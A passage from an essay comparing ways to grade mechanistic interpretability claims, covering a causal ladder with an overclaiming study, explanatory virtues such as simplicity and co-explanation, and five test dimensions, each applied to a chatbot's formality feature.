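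The rate also depends on the coding rules. "May encode" counted as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that there is only one, even if the authors meant only the one they had found. When Joshi and colleagues excused gaps that came only from such conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47.0%. They warn against treating the rate as evidence that the findings are wrong, and mention one paper with gaps whose results several groups have replicated.

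The vocabulary is unsettled even within the paper. Its codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but its closing checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. An author whose only evidence is a probe could write "encodes", pass the checklist, and still score a gap of two in the study.

### Ranking explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also have a grading scheme, for choosing between rival explanations. They collect about a dozen "explanatory virtues", properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for the choice.

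A fruitful explanation gives high probability to data that the researcher didn't have when she came up with it. Simplicity is harder to define, because it could mean the number of things an explanation refers to or its length in bits, and these measures can rank explanations differently. For autoencoders, counting active features does little to stop researchers from adding more features to the dictionary, while measuring the length of the whole description gives them some reason to stop.

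"Hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would improve

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

"The seasons change when Zeus wants them to" does badly, at least in spirit, because swapping Zeus for another god would make no difference.

Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for linking observations. For two observations x₁ and x₂ it is

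log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose an explanation assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reply having no contractions, 0.5 to it ending with "Yours sincerely", and 0.4 to both. The score is ln(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47. If the explanation treated the two features as independent, the probability of both would be 0.25 and the score would be zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research does poorly on this measure because researchers usually study circuits one at a time and pay less attention to how they fit together.

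They are most hopeful about "compact proofs", which use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof or both, so the method tests the explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh the virtues according to their own purposes, with no formula for combining them. Two people could therefore agree on every score and still prefer different explanations.

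### Five kinds of test

Barez and colleagues propose measuring any mechanistic finding in five ways.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers change the parts it picks out? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do those parts account for? |
| Stability | Does the finding hold up with new random seeds, other settings and reworded inputs? |
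| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors? |

They want authors to report all five, including the unflattering ones, and to compare each finding with simple baselines such as random directions. For causal validity, two of the measures are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part ÷ normal performance)

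specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| ÷ sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviours

Suppose the chatbot averages 0.80 on a formality scale from 0 to 1 on prompts that normally get formal replies, and 0.76 with the tone feature removed. The necessity score is then 1 − 0.76/0.80 = 0.05. Suppose also that amplifying the feature on everyday prompts raises formality by 0.6 and lowers factual accuracy, the only control, by 0.2. The specificity score is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Testing more behaviours and finding more side effects would lower this score, so it means little without the list of controls.

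Barez and colleagues admit that other measures might be equally good, that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis, and that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies. Testing human interpretability is especially demanding because it requires experiments with people.

### The tone feature under each scheme

| Scheme | Result | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions | Not mechanistic | Nobody has shown how the feature changes the tone |
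| Causal ladder | Intervention | "Amplifying it makes replies more formal" is justified, but "the model represents formality here" is not |
| Explanatory virtues | Simple, but easy to vary | The label "formality" has rivals that fit equally well |
| Five dimensions | Necessity 0.05, specificity 0.75, the rest still to measure | The feature is a strong control with a side effect, and the chatbot may hardly rely on it |

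The verdict under the four conditions, "not mechanistic", leaves out most of the detail. The tone of a whole reply is a property of the system, so the researcher would have to restate her result as a change in the probabilities of formal words, which is easy to do. Whether the feature is real remains open, and the claim is falsifiable if she says beforehand how large an effect she expects. The claim fails because it gives no chain of causes. A reader who saw only that verdict couldn't distinguish her result from that of a probe nobody had tested by intervention.

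An author can use the ladder to decide how to word the result, but a barely detectable change in tone and a dramatic one are both on the intervention rung. Joshi and colleagues would want her to support the stronger wording by showing that the feature has the same effect in other kinds of text and affects little else. Ideally, they would also want her to show that the effect of changing the feature combines with the model's other computations as a causal model predicts.

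The virtues are most useful for choosing her next experiment. "Politeness" or "legal language" might fit her results as well as "formality" does. She could check whether the feature is active in a polite but chatty thank-you note, and whether amplifying it produces legal terms in a reply about cooking.

A developer who wanted to use the feature in a product would learn most from the five dimensions, since they include its side effects and how it behaves when users rephrase their requests. But the low necessity score is ambiguous because other components may have compensated for the loss of the feature.

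### Does grading replace a definition?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues don't replace a sharp boundary. In their scheme, an explanation has to meet the four conditions before anyone ranks it as a mechanistic explanation, so the tone feature wouldn't get a ranking. Someone could ignore that rule and still use the virtues, since the formulas don't require an explanation to meet the conditions.

The pilot study's ladder contains a definition of "mechanistic", even though grading claims seems to depend less on that word than drawing a sharp boundary does. A researcher can report the effect of an intervention without using the word, but the study had to assign words to rungs, and one table in its codebook labels the top rung "mechanistic". That rung mixes claims that a part is necessary, that a circuit is the only one and that a head performs a certain operation, which are quite different. The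 coders' disagreements about wording suggest that the dispute over "mechanistic" had partly turned into disputes over "encodes", "represents" and "the".

Something that explains nothing can also get high scores on the five dimensions. If a researcher names the entire network as the part responsible for a behaviour, the sufficiency score is exactly 1, because nothing outside the network is left to replace. Low scores on specificity and on helping people would expose this case. But a smaller group of components could score well on all the causal measures without anyone knowing what each component does or how they work together. To notice that this was missing, a reader would need some idea of what a mechanistic explanation should contain.

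So grading each claim is a better way than a label to decide how far to trust a result, but researchers still need a definition of what they are ultimately trying to find. That definition can be less exact than one that decides which papers count. If "a causal chain without unexplained gaps" describes the top of a scale, two people can disagree about whether a small gap matters and still give the explanation nearly the same grade.
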